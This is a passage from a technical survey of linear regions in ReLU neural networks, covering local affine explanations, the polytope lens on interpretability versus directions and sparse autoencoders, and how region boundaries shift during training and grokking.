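Moving from (0.8, 0.1) to (1.1, 0.1) leaves the class the same and barely changes the output, but it reverses the explanation. Both coordinates count towards class 1 at the first point and against it at the second, where only the constant term keeps the output positive.

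The reversal seems correct to me, because exclusive-or does depend on $x_1$ in both directions and the map gives the right slope at each point. But giving the slope at a point is a narrower task than explaining why the network chose class 1. Someone who used the map at (0.8, 0.1) as a general rule would expect raising $x_1$ to 1.6 to give an output of 1.2, still firmly in class 1, but the actual output is −0.2, which is class 0.

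At (−1, 0) all the map's coefficients are zero and the constant alone determines the output, so the map gives no information about either input. The inputs still matter, because moving to (1, 0) changes the class. The coefficients are also all zero in any deeper network wherever all the units of one layer are off, unless a residual connection carries information past that layer.

### How far the map can be trusted

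The map is only guaranteed to hold up to the nearest region boundary. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, showed how to compute this distance exactly. If $z_j$ is the sum that hidden unit $j$ receives before its ReLU, the distance is

$$\min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_j(x) \rVert}$$

Each ratio is the distance to a flat surface. A unit's true boundary bends only outside the region, so the bends do not affect the minimum. For the input (0.8, 0.1), the second unit receives −0.1 and its gradient has length $\sqrt{2}$, so its ratio is $0.1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.07$.

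Barua and colleagues tried to measure how far an input can move before "what-if" claims about a trained network stop being valid. Their smallest dataset, Iris, has 150 flowers with four measurements each. For a network with hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, they report a median distance of 0.109 standard deviations from a flower to the boundary of its linear region. A step of 0.5 standard deviations could take 93% of the test flowers out of their regions.

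The true distances could be smaller or larger than these figures, because Barua and colleagues divide each $z_j$ by the length of the unit's own weight vector instead of the length of its gradient with respect to the input. The two lengths are equal in the first layer. In later layers, dividing by the length of the weight vector gives a distance in the space of the previous layer's outputs. If the earlier layers stretch a small input change tenfold, a boundary that appears to be 0.1 away is 0.01 away in the input space.

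As the previous section noted, two images rarely fall in the same region of a standard classifier. Even for simple networks, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) found in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* that fewer than 1% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset shared a linear map with another digit.

Even where the map holds, it may be too long to read. The simplest network that Sattelberg and colleagues trained on MNIST had one hidden layer of 128 units. For a single digit, this network's $A$ has 7,840 entries, one for each pair of pixel and class. Stating where the map is valid takes up to 128 inequalities with 784 coefficients each, or about 100,000 more numbers. Displaying the rows of $A$ as images sometimes helps. Sattelberg and colleagues found that the rows for this small network resembled idealised digits, but those for ResNet-152, a much deeper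 network, were harder to interpret.

### Training networks to have larger regions

To make small regions larger, Lee and colleagues in 2019 added a term to the training loss that rewards a large distance between each training example and its nearest region boundary. The exact minimum distance is awkward to optimise, so they used a smoother approximation, and for large images they computed gradients for a random sample of input coordinates. This let them apply the method to a residual network with colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) had used a similar term to guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change its class. It reports that regions were small in normally trained networks with one hidden layer and visibly larger with the extra term.

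This approach can make a gradient stable over a wider area, but it can't explain an already trained network, since it produces a different one. It also can't remove reversals in the gradient's sign that the task requires. The output of any network that computes exclusive-or must rise with $x_1$ for some values of $x_2$ and fall for others, however large the network's regions are.

### Merging regions

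Another response is to keep the trained network and group its regions. Sattelberg and colleagues computed the affine map for every MNIST training image and clustered the maps separately for each of the ten classes. They then replaced each test image's map with the nearest cluster averages and checked whether the predicted digit was still correct. The table gives the percentage of the 10,000 test images classified correctly.

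| Maps kept per class | One hidden layer | Small convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (original network) | 96.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| 1 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 89.8 |

The row with one map per class is the most informative because it applies the same average map to every image, which tests whether the local maps work outside their own regions. They largely do for the network with one hidden layer, but for Inception-v3, a deep image classifier, the average map does no better than guessing.

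With ten maps per class, Inception-v3 recovers to 96.6%, but choosing among the ten requires running the original network to compute the image's own map, and that choice may already contain much of the answer. Sattelberg and colleagues offer the clusters only as a tool for analysis and warn that MNIST is close to linear, which may have skewed the results.

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) builds a usable replacement model. It first trains a student network with a single wide hidden layer to imitate the original network. It then clusters the student's activation patterns into 10 to 150 groups, called regimes, and fits a new linear model in each. Another linear model is trained to predict which regime an input falls into, so that a reader can see why a particular local model applies. The regimes may or may not follow differences in meaning.

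The tests of REALM used three image datasets and three tabular datasets: hourly bike rentals, California house prices and types of forest cover. For the tabular datasets, the original networks had hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and the students had 256 units. The first two columns below give prediction error, so lower is better. The last column gives AUC, a measure of classification quality on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

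| Model | Bike rentals | House prices | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear model | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
| XGBoost (many combined decision trees) | 89.4 | 0.461 | 0.986 |
| Original network | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |

REALM is clearly better than a single linear model, but on bike rentals its error is still more than 1.5 times the original network's. A bigger problem for using it as an explanation is that Cheng and colleagues score it against the true answers and don't report how often it agrees with the original network. Two models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. REALM's local models also don't match the network exactly, because they are fitted afresh instead of taken from it.

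The local models are not especially short either. In the largest regime for each tabular dataset, they kept all 8 features for house prices, all 54 for forest cover and about 17 of 19 for bike rentals. For images, they use features from the student's convolutional layer, so their coefficients do not refer directly to pixels. Coefficients can also still change sign between regimes after the merging. For house prices, the coefficient for house age is +0.74 in one regime and −0.33 in another. A reader would need to know why a house falls into one regime and not the other, but with 150 regimes the linear model that predicts regime assignment reached an AUC of only 0.74.

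### Explanations from a region's inequalities

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, keep the original network and use the boundaries of the region as well as the linear map inside it. To explain why the network chose a class, their method lists the inequalities that define the region, adds the condition that the chosen class has the highest score, and uses linear programs to remove redundant inequalities.

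In the exclusive-or network, the point (0.8, 0.1) lies in the region where $s$ is between 0 and 1, and the network predicts class 1 there when $s$ is above 0.5. The lower limit of 0 is then redundant, so the minimal explanation within this region is that $s$ lies between 0.5 and 1. This is correct and much easier to use than a gradient, since it includes the range where it holds. But the upper limit is misleading, because 1 is only the point where a different affine map takes over, and the network predicts class 1 all the way up to 1.5.

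The method also explains why the network did not predict some other class. If the network predicts that class somewhere in the same region, the explanation is the difference between the two classes' affine maps. Otherwise, the method searches the activation patterns that differ in one unit, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the network predicts that class somewhere. It then returns the inequalities for the units that changed.

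This helps at (−1, 0), where the gradient is zero. The network can't predict class 1 anywhere in that region, but it can once $h_1$ switches on, so the explanation is that $s$ is below 0. A user then knows which way to move the input. Crossing the wall at $s = 0$ is necessary but not sufficient, because an input with $s = 0.2$ is still in class 0. In larger networks the search can also be slow, since the number of patterns to check may double with every added unit. The region with the fewest changed units also need not be the nearest by distance.

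Woods and colleagues report no experiments. They call their explanations "arguably not very satisfying", because the constraints are numerous and complex, and say that the method needs feedback from real users. Barua and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues ran experiments, but neither group tested whether the explanations help anyone. To test this directly, researchers could show people the explanation for one input and ask them to predict the network's output for altered inputs, some inside the region and some outside. The researchers could then compare these answers with those of people who had seen only the original prediction.

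## Whether region boundaries follow differences in meaning

Two images almost never fall in the same linear region of a standard classifier, so a single region is too small to serve as a category. A group of neighbouring regions might work better. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest attempt to turn this idea into a method. It proposes groups of polytopes (its term for linear regions) as the basic unit for describing what a network has learned, in place of individual neurons or directions.

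These regions divide a hidden layer's *activation space* instead of the input space. The numbers entering a hidden layer are the coordinates of a point in this space, and the units from that layer onwards divide the space into regions, just as a whole network divides its input space. For inception5a, a late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, the activation space has 40,768 dimensions.

### Why neurons and directions may not be enough

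A hidden unit, or *neuron*, often responds to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show one neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and another in the language model GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired". Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic* and neurons with a single meaning *monosemantic*.

Many researchers therefore look for features in *directions*, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 perpendicular directions. Representing more features than that is called *superposition*. Some directions must then overlap, so activity along one also produces weak activity along others. A ReLU can remove this interference if it stays below the unit's threshold. Black and colleagues argue that an account based only on directions leaves out this nonlinear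 step.

Multiplying a vector by a constant can change the network's prediction, which is another problem for the view that a vector's direction gives its meaning and its length gives only the strength. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They point out that a cheetah is still a big cat and that scaling often leads to a related class, which counts in favour of directions. Scale also changes the prediction in the exclusive-or network. The inputs $(t/2, t/2)$ with positive $t$ all lie in one direction, but the network predicts class 0 when $t$ is below 0.5, class 1 between 0.5 and 1.5, and class 0 again above 1.5.

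Inside a region these complications disappear, because the network is affine there. Crossing a wall into the next region switches one unit. If unit $k$ turns on, the matrix of the affine map changes from $A$ to

$$A' = A + u_k g_k^\top$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the sum that the unit receives, and $u_k$ contains the rates at which the outputs respond to the unit. Most of the network's computation stays the same, so neighbouring regions should usually have similar maps. The *Hamming distance* between two activation patterns, which is the number of units whose states differ, then gives a rough idea of how different the maps are. A network that needs to treat two inputs alike can send them to nearby regions. Black and colleagues therefore propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps.

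This argument assumes, as they acknowledge, that no single unit has unusually large weights. The exclusive-or network violates this assumption, because crossing $s = 1$ turns on $h_2$, for which $g$ is (1, 1) and $u$ is −2, and so changes the map from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). In a network with thousands of units, one unit will usually matter much less, but crossing a few of the region boundaries could still change the map a great deal.

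### Clusters with a single meaning

Black and colleagues predicted that a polysemantic direction would pass through several groups of regions, each with its own meaning. They searched for these groups with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points. In InceptionV1, they clustered the activations at one fixed position in the image. In GPT-2 small, they clustered activations in the MLP layers, which are ordinary layers of units like those described so far. Language models alternate these with attention layers, which move information between words. Sharkey explained on the Alignment Forum that they took six tokens from each 1,024-token passage and clustered the full vector of 3,072 hidden units.

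Most of the clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, an emotional state or strings of DNA. The researchers then clustered activation patterns by Hamming distance. GPT-2 has smooth GELU activations, so "on" only means above a threshold. These clusters were also mostly coherent. One in an early layer combined "http" with "https", while later layers had clusters for decimal points, spans of time and terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

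They found this mildly surprising, because a pattern discards the size of every activation. Their explanation is that the thousands of inequalities behind a pattern confine the activations to a small part of the space. That seems right, but it weakens the result as evidence that region boundaries follow differences in meaning. If a pattern mostly reflects a point's location, then clusters of patterns may show only that nearby activations have similar meanings, which the clusters of raw activations had already shown.

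The results for directions supported the prediction less well. Black and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every activation vector as a sum of non-negative multiples of a few shared directions, to layer 4 of GPT-2 small. They extracted 64 directions and checked which clusters the best-aligned activations belonged to. These directions were largely monosemantic, as were those from InceptionV1. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions keep a coherent meaning across all the regions of a layer. However, they examined only the activations most closely aligned with each direction, so weaker matches could have had other meanings.

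They still count this prediction as supported. The evidence supports the part about regions, but it doesn't show that regions do better than well-chosen directions. A commenter on the forum proposed a harder test, which is to reduce each activation vector to its position along a polysemantic direction and see whether those positions form clusters with distinct meanings. Such clusters would have been surprising. Clustering whole vectors tests the much more intuitive claim that a network gives similar inputs similar representations.

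### Boundary density between classes

The next prediction was that a network would place more region boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Images of different classes also tend to have activations that are further apart, which would put more boundaries between them anyway. Black and colleagues therefore divided by distance. For activation vectors $a$ and $b$ with patterns $q(a)$ and $q(b)$, their measure of region density is

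$$\frac{d_H\big(q(a), q(b)\big)}{\lVert a - b \rVert}$$

where $d_H$ is the Hamming distance. They then divided each value by the average over all pairs.

Hamming distance can miss boundaries, because a unit that switches on and then off again between $a$ and $b$ adds nothing to it. In the earlier network with $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h_1 - h_2)$, moving in a straight line from (2, −2) to (−2, 2) turns $h_1$ off, $h_2$ on, and $g$ on and later off. That makes four switches, but the Hamming distance is only 2.

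In the trained InceptionV1, density was lower within classes than between them, and the gap widened in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues expected the widening because early layers represent lines and curves, which carry little information about an image's class. They describe the difference as small but significant, with a t-statistic of −14.7 on about 1,873 degrees of freedom. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the gap need not be large. If both groups have similar, roughly normal spreads, the gap is between one third and two thirds of a standard deviation, depending on the group sizes. A random same-class pair would then have a lower density than a random different-class pair about 60 to 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

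The difference was absent in an untrained network, which suggests that training produced it. But Black and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that their untrained network mapped different images to the same output, possibly because of a quirk in their version of InceptionV1. A random network that mapped different images to different outputs would have been a more informative control.

Dividing by distance may not fully remove the effect of distance either. Consider a single layer with random weights and no biases, and two activation vectors of equal length at an angle $\theta$. Each unit has a probability of $\theta/\pi$ of being on for one vector and off for the other, while the distance between the vectors is proportional to $2\sin(\theta/2)$. The ratio of this probability to the distance is about 11% higher at a right angle than at a very small angle. Pairs that are further apart would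 therefore score slightly higher even if the boundaries were unrelated to the classes. Testing an untrained network would reveal this bias only if different classes were also further apart in that network. Comparing same-class and different-class pairs at matched distances and angles would be a better check.

Black and colleagues also moved gradually from one image's activations to another's and estimated the density of region boundaries along the path. In one early layer, density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed often. They call this trend relatively weak and the evidence tentative. On average over 200 such paths, the lower layers showed a rise in the middle, which they suggest occurs because the path leaves the range of typical activations. In later layers, density fell and the curve flattened.

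### Scaling an activation vector

Black and colleagues' remaining prediction was that region boundaries mark the range of scales over which a direction keeps its meaning. If so, the predicted class should tend to change where a scaled vector crosses many boundaries.

They found a peak in density, but it lay between the origin and the original activation vector, about halfway for the two images they show. When they scaled vectors up, density fell and the class still changed many times. They conclude that dense boundaries mark at most the inner limit of the range. The peak also appeared for directions made of random noise, so it does not require the vector to represent anything.

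Low density at large scales is a property of every ReLU network. As a vector grows, the constants in each unit's sum become negligible, so eventually no unit switches and the vector stays in one region. The class can still change there. If $a_i$ is the template for class $i$ in that region and $c_i$ is its constant, then scaling the activations $h$ by $\alpha$ gives the score

$$z_i = \alpha \, (a_i \cdot h) + c_i$$

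One class can overtake another as $\alpha$ grows without the vector crossing a region boundary. The class changes in the exclusive-or network also lie away from its region boundaries, so the prediction was doubtful from the start as a claim about where individual class changes happen.

The untrained network had no peak, but this may be weak evidence that region boundaries follow meaning. Networks often start training with all their biases at zero. In such a network, multiplying an activation vector by a positive constant multiplies every later unit's sum by the same constant, so no unit switches on or off and no peak can occur. If the control network started this way, its missing peak would show only that training had changed the biases.

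Activation patterns may still help to identify unusual inputs. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) clusters inputs by the Hamming distance between their patterns, so two inputs are close if they turn on almost the same units. It uses the patterns to describe normal inputs, a more modest aim than finding where a direction changes meaning.

### The case for directions

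In the forum discussion, one commenter raised a problem specific to language models. GPT-2 applies a step called *LayerNorm* before every attention and MLP layer. Leaving aside some learned constants, it subtracts the mean $m(x)$ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

Doubling $x$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so LayerNorm's output stays the same. Rescaling preserves a feature that is a direction, but it could move the vector out of a feature that is a region, and the amount of rescaling depends on everything else the model is representing at the time. The commenter suggested that this should push models towards using meaningful directions.

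Sharkey agreed that this seemed reasonable but said the team had not thought much about LayerNorm. Sharkey added that directions and regions can both be meaningful. For example, if every boundary passes through the origin, each region extends forever and is in effect a set of directions. On this view, regions are needed only to explain what a perfectly linear model can't.

A follow-up post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, works out the consequence for a single MLP layer. LayerNorm sends all positive multiples of a vector to the same point, so the layer applies the same affine map to all of them. The title uses "monosemantic" only in this sense, and the direction need not have a meaning that a person would recognise. As the discussion below the post makes clear, the result covers only a vector that lies purely along one direction. Adding other features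 can still move the vector into a different region. The result also does not carry over to later layers, because the model adds the MLP layer's output $m$ back to its input. Scaling the input by $\alpha$ therefore gives $\alpha x + m$, whose direction depends on $\alpha$.

The result also depends on the architecture. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed every LayerNorm layer from every GPT-2 model by fine-tuning. Scale could matter again in these models, so it would be natural to repeat the scaling experiment on them.

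The commenter also rejected the idea that interpreting directions means assuming a linear network. Researchers can look for meaningful directions before and after a nonlinear step, then explain how the step turns one set into the other. The commenter's example was a network that had learned modular addition and been reverse-engineered. The commenter's most important objection was that every ReLU network manipulates regions, even one with random weights. A case for using regions therefore has to show that they make the computation easier to understand than directions do, and the experiments in the 2022 paper didn't test this.

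Regions are clearly worse than directions for breaking a representation into parts. Another commenter asked how regions would help separate "sunny day" from "duck" in a photo of a duck on a sunny day. Sharkey replied that a small region can have one meaning that combines several features, and that clustering won't separate them. The paper makes the same point by comparing clusters to a long list of directions, only one of which can be active at a time. Covering 100 subjects in 10 kinds of weather could take 1,000 clusters, while 110 directions would be enough if they combined by addition.

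Sharkey suggested looking for directions in the space of activation patterns. These directions would describe shared routes through several layers. But Sharkey strongly expected them to interact, in which case adding them up would not always work.

### Comparisons since 2022

No one appears to have published a replication of the three tests, or a study that scores groups of activation patterns against directions on the same model and data. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) still cites the 2022 paper for the view that each region has a single meaning even where directions have several, which is a stronger claim than the matrix factorisation results justify.

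Meanwhile, the case for directions has improved. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into nameable features, give each feature its own direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared 100 random features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. So at least part of the problem with neurons can be solved without using regions.

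Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *From Directions to Regions*. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 overlapping Gaussian clouds to the activations of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each cloud has its own centre and ten directions, so the method describes an activation by its cloud and its position within that cloud. This partly addresses Sharkey's concern about decomposition, since the position can vary independently of the choice of cloud.

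The experiment tested whether intervening on parts of this description could change one specific variable in the model's computation, such as the continent it associates with a city. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Of the three methods, only DAS (last column) needs labelled examples of the variable to find its features.

| Model | Variable | Sparse autoencoder | Gaussian regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
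| Gemma | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma | Position of answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama | Position of answer | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The Gaussian regions beat sparse autoencoders on all eight tasks. In Gemma, when Shafran and colleagues used only the regions' centres, accuracy on the three geographical variables hardly changed, but accuracy on the position of the answer in a multiple-choice question fell from 80% to 39%. Some variables therefore seem to depend on which region an activation is in, and others on directions within the region.

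Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts made up 96% of the total magnitude of their decompositions, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. This comparison is less convincing because they judged the two methods differently. For the autoencoders, a language model checked whether an existing description of each feature fitted the context. For positions within a cloud, graduate students judged whether the nearest examples shared a concept that the most distant examples lacked.

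These results favour local structure over a single global set of directions, but they do not specifically support the polytope lens. The clouds come from a statistical model of where activations lie, and their edges need not coincide with where any unit switches. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. It finds that sparse autoencoders break curved structures into many local, partly redundant features, and argues that researchers should study groups of features together.

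In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study something closer to activation patterns, but in a sparse autoencoder's neurons rather than the original model's units. They argue that a single neuron can be active on too many inputs, while a full pattern can hold for too few because it fixes the state of every neuron. They therefore consider the inputs that turn on a chosen few neurons, whatever the state of the rest.

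With ReLU neurons, each choice gives an intersection of half-spaces. Zhang and colleagues prove that some such intersection can separate a concept from everything else exactly when no other example lies in, or arbitrarily close to, the concept's *convex hull* (the smallest convex set that contains it). For one neuron to be enough, the convex hulls of the concept and of everything else must stay apart. In exclusive-or, the segment between the class-1 corners, (0, 1) and (1, 0), crosses the segment between the class-0 corners, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so one half-space cannot separate the classes. Neither class-0 corner lies on the class-1 segment, so an intersection of half-spaces can. Two are enough, for example $s > 0.5$ and $s < 1.5$, where $s$ is the sum of the coordinates.

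Zhang and colleagues measured the match with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed examples and false alarms. On photographs of tench, a kind of fish, combining five neurons raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. They tested 15 concepts, made up of ten classes of photograph and five star ratings of review sentences. With a ReLU autoencoder, several neurons together gave the best score for 13 of these concepts. But another type of autoencoder keeps only the highest-scoring neurons on, and a single neuron from it did at least as well as any combination for 12 of the 15. Whether one neuron or several best matches a concept therefore depends partly on the type of autoencoder.

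*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds features from groups of the model's own neurons in MLP layers. These features match sparse autoencoders on interpretability benchmarks and steer the model's output better. The paper finds that the groups combine by addition, a kind of decomposition that clusters of regions lack.

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Cammarata that neurons that seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern. If people have no word for that pattern, someone who inspects the examples that activate the neuron could mistake one meaning for several. Tests of regions and directions have the same problem when they rely on people or language models to name what they find.

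## How the regions change during training

Most experiments in the previous section were done on networks after training. Measuring the regions repeatedly during training shows when the boundaries move and what else changes at the same time. Much of this work concerns *grokking*, in which a network's accuracy on new examples rises long after its accuracy on the training examples has reached nearly 100%.

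### Counting boundaries near a data point

Most of an image classifier's regions are far from any real image, so Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimate only how many unit boundaries pass close to a given input $x$. They pick $P$ random perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_P$ and a radius $r$, and form the $2P$ points $x \pm r v_p$. In most of their experiments, $P$ is 25 and $r$ is 0.005. They feed the points into the first layer and count the units that are on at some points and off at others, since each such unit's boundary must pass between those points. They then feed the layer's outputs into the second layer, repeat the count, and continue through the network. The total over all layers is their measure of *local complexity*.

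For a first-layer unit with weights $w$ that receives the sum $z$ at $x$, the test amounts to

$$|z| < r \max_p |w \cdot v_p|$$

In a 784-pixel scan, the largest of 25 random components of $w$ is typically about 8% of the length of $w$. With $r = 0.005$, a boundary therefore usually counts only if it is within about 0.0004 of the scan.

From the second layer on, the count is approximate, because earlier layers bend the neighbourhood and 50 points can't capture its new shape. Humayun and colleagues found little distortion in a convolutional network for radii up to 0.014, but at larger radii it grew quickly with depth. They also compared the method with exact region counts from SplineCam for a small network, at 20 points during training, and both measures fell, rose and fell again.

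The count depends on the radius even in the exclusive-or network. At (0.8, 0.1), with directions along the two axes, the count is 0 for a radius of 0.05, 1 for a radius of 0.2 and 2 for a radius of 1.

### Region migration

Humayun and colleagues tracked local complexity in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten classes of larger photographs). They also tracked it in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare and a transformer that learned modular addition. Local complexity around the data typically fell at first, rose while the network was fitting the training examples, and then fell again in a phase they call *region migration*. The first fall did not appear when training started from unusually large weights.

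The late fall in local complexity coincided with gains in accuracy. In many of these networks, the gains were on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, and accuracy on ordinary test examples had already levelled off. Humayun and colleagues call this *delayed robustness*. In one network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, local complexity began its final fall after about 10,000 training steps, around the time adversarial accuracy began to rise. They also saw delayed gains in ordinary accuracy on modular addition and on MNIST with the starting weights scaled up eightfold.

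Local complexity also fell around random points, so the region boundaries had to be gathering somewhere else. To find them, Humayun and colleagues computed exact slices of the MNIST network with enlarged starting weights. At step 95,381, two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two of equal area away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. Regions were therefore denser near the decision boundary at that step, and images of slices at successive stages of training provide evidence that they had moved there.

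Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, derived a formula for the average number of units that switch along a line through the input space of a random network. The formula accurately predicted the counts before training on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, a standard set of tumour measurements. Training lowered the number of switches between examples of the same class and raised it between examples of different classes.

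It makes sense that a classifier would end up this way. Its output can be nearly flat around each class but has to change quickly between classes, and a piecewise-linear function can only change slope at a region boundary. But this doesn't explain why the migration happens so late, and Humayun and colleagues say they don't know.

The pattern also depends on the architecture. GELU networks behaved much like ReLU ones, but batch normalisation made a large difference. It recentres each unit's sum, which tends to keep the unit's boundary close to the data. Adding it to a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 raised local complexity, weakened the late fall and removed the delayed robustness. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising throughout training. Neighbourhood size also mattered, since the second fall in the shallowest MNIST network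 appeared with a large radius but not with a small one.

### A formal definition of local complexity

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity in a way that makes it easier to prove things about it. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each hidden unit's bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly. They then take the average amount of boundary in a shrinking ball around $x$:

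$$f(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{vol}_{d-1}(\mathcal{B} \cap B_\epsilon(x))\big]}{\mathrm{vol}_d(B_\epsilon(x))}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of all region boundaries and $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the ball of radius $\epsilon$. For two inputs, $f(x)$ is the expected length of boundary per unit of area. The local complexity LC is the average of $f$ over the data distribution. They show that it is approximately a sum over hidden units,

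$$\mathrm{LC} \approx \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\, \lVert \nabla z_i(x) \rVert \; \varphi_\sigma(z_i(x)) \,\big]$$

where $z_i$ is the sum that unit $i$ receives and $\varphi_\sigma$ is the Gaussian density with standard deviation $\sigma$. (A unit counts only at inputs where some path of active units connects it to the output.) The density is largest when $z_i$ is near zero, so a unit contributes most when its boundary is close to the data.

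In the exclusive-or network with $\sigma = 0.1$, $f$ is about 3.4 at (0.8, 0.1), which is close to a boundary, and about 0.00004 at (0.4, 0.1), halfway between the two boundaries. But $f$ also depends on the size of the weights, so it can change even when no boundary moves. For example, multiplying the hidden weights and biases by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves the network's function and regions unchanged, yet $f$ at (0.8, 0.1) drops almost to zero.

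### The bound from weight decay

*Weight decay*, a standard addition to training, pulls every weight towards zero. Patel and Montúfar connect it to local complexity (LC) using the fact that $\varphi_\sigma$ never exceeds $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\sigma)$, so LC is at most this constant times the sum of the gradient lengths. The gradients for layer $l$ are the rows of $W_l D_{l-1} \cdots D_1 W_1$. Each $D_i$ only sets rows to zero, which cannot make a matrix larger, so the size of this product is at most the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Small weights therefore limit how much boundary can lie near the data.

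They state the result in terms of the *representation cost*, which is the smallest overall weight size that can produce the same function. That version can't hold for every choice of weights. If the data lie very close to a boundary, the rescaling above can raise the local complexity many times over while leaving the representation cost the same. However, the argument does give a bound in terms of the network's own weights. If $\lVert \theta \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of all squared parameters and hidden layer $l$ has $n_l$ units, then

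$$\mathrm{LC} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma} \sum_{l} \sqrt{n_l} \left( \frac{\lVert \theta \rVert}{\sqrt{l}} \right)^{l}$$

The last step relates $\lVert \theta \rVert$ to the strength of the weight decay, $\lambda$. Patel and Montúfar use the result, from earlier work on grokking, that late in training $\lVert \theta \rVert$ is proportional to $(\log 1/\lambda)^{1/L}$ in a network with $L$ layers of weights. Local complexity is then at most of order $\log(1/\lambda)$. This dependence is weak, since cutting $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the bound.

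This step assumes that training follows the gradient in very small steps with weight decay, and lasts long enough for the weights to move far from their starting values. It also assumes the formula for weight size, which earlier researchers proved only for networks that are smooth everywhere. Because ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere, Patel and Montúfar call the result informal. The bound also does not depend on where the data lie, and it predicts neither a sudden late fall nor a build-up near the decision boundary.

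In their MNIST experiments, local complexity dropped earlier and ended lower with stronger weight decay. The quantity in the bound accounted for about 70% of the variation in the final values. Humayun and colleagues, however, report that raising weight decay from 0 to 1 in their MNIST network delayed the gain in robustness, and that in a convolutional network weight decay could either speed up or delay the migration. The effect of weight decay on timing therefore remains unclear.

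Patel and Montúfar also prove that low local complexity limits the average steepness of the network's output, which could explain the gain in robustness. But this limit loosens as later layers amplify their inputs more. With ordinary starting weights, the output sometimes became steeper on average even as local complexity fell and robustness improved. Patel and Montúfar leave a bound on generalisation to future work.

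### Region statistics as predictors of generalisation

Researchers tested region statistics as predictors well before the work on migration. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained thousands of fully connected networks, including 2,160 that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly. They counted how many units switched along a closed path through shifted copies of a test image. They also measured the *Jacobian norm*, the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries, using the softmax probabilities as outputs.

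Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian norm and the switch count were both lower near training data than away from it. When they changed one training choice at a time, such as replacing random labels with correct ones, both measures mostly tracked generalisation. The exception was the switch count, which did not track it when they compared training on small batches with training on the full dataset. Across networks of many different sizes, the Jacobian norm still tracked the gap between training and test accuracy, but the switch count generally did not, because it depended heavily on the number of units.

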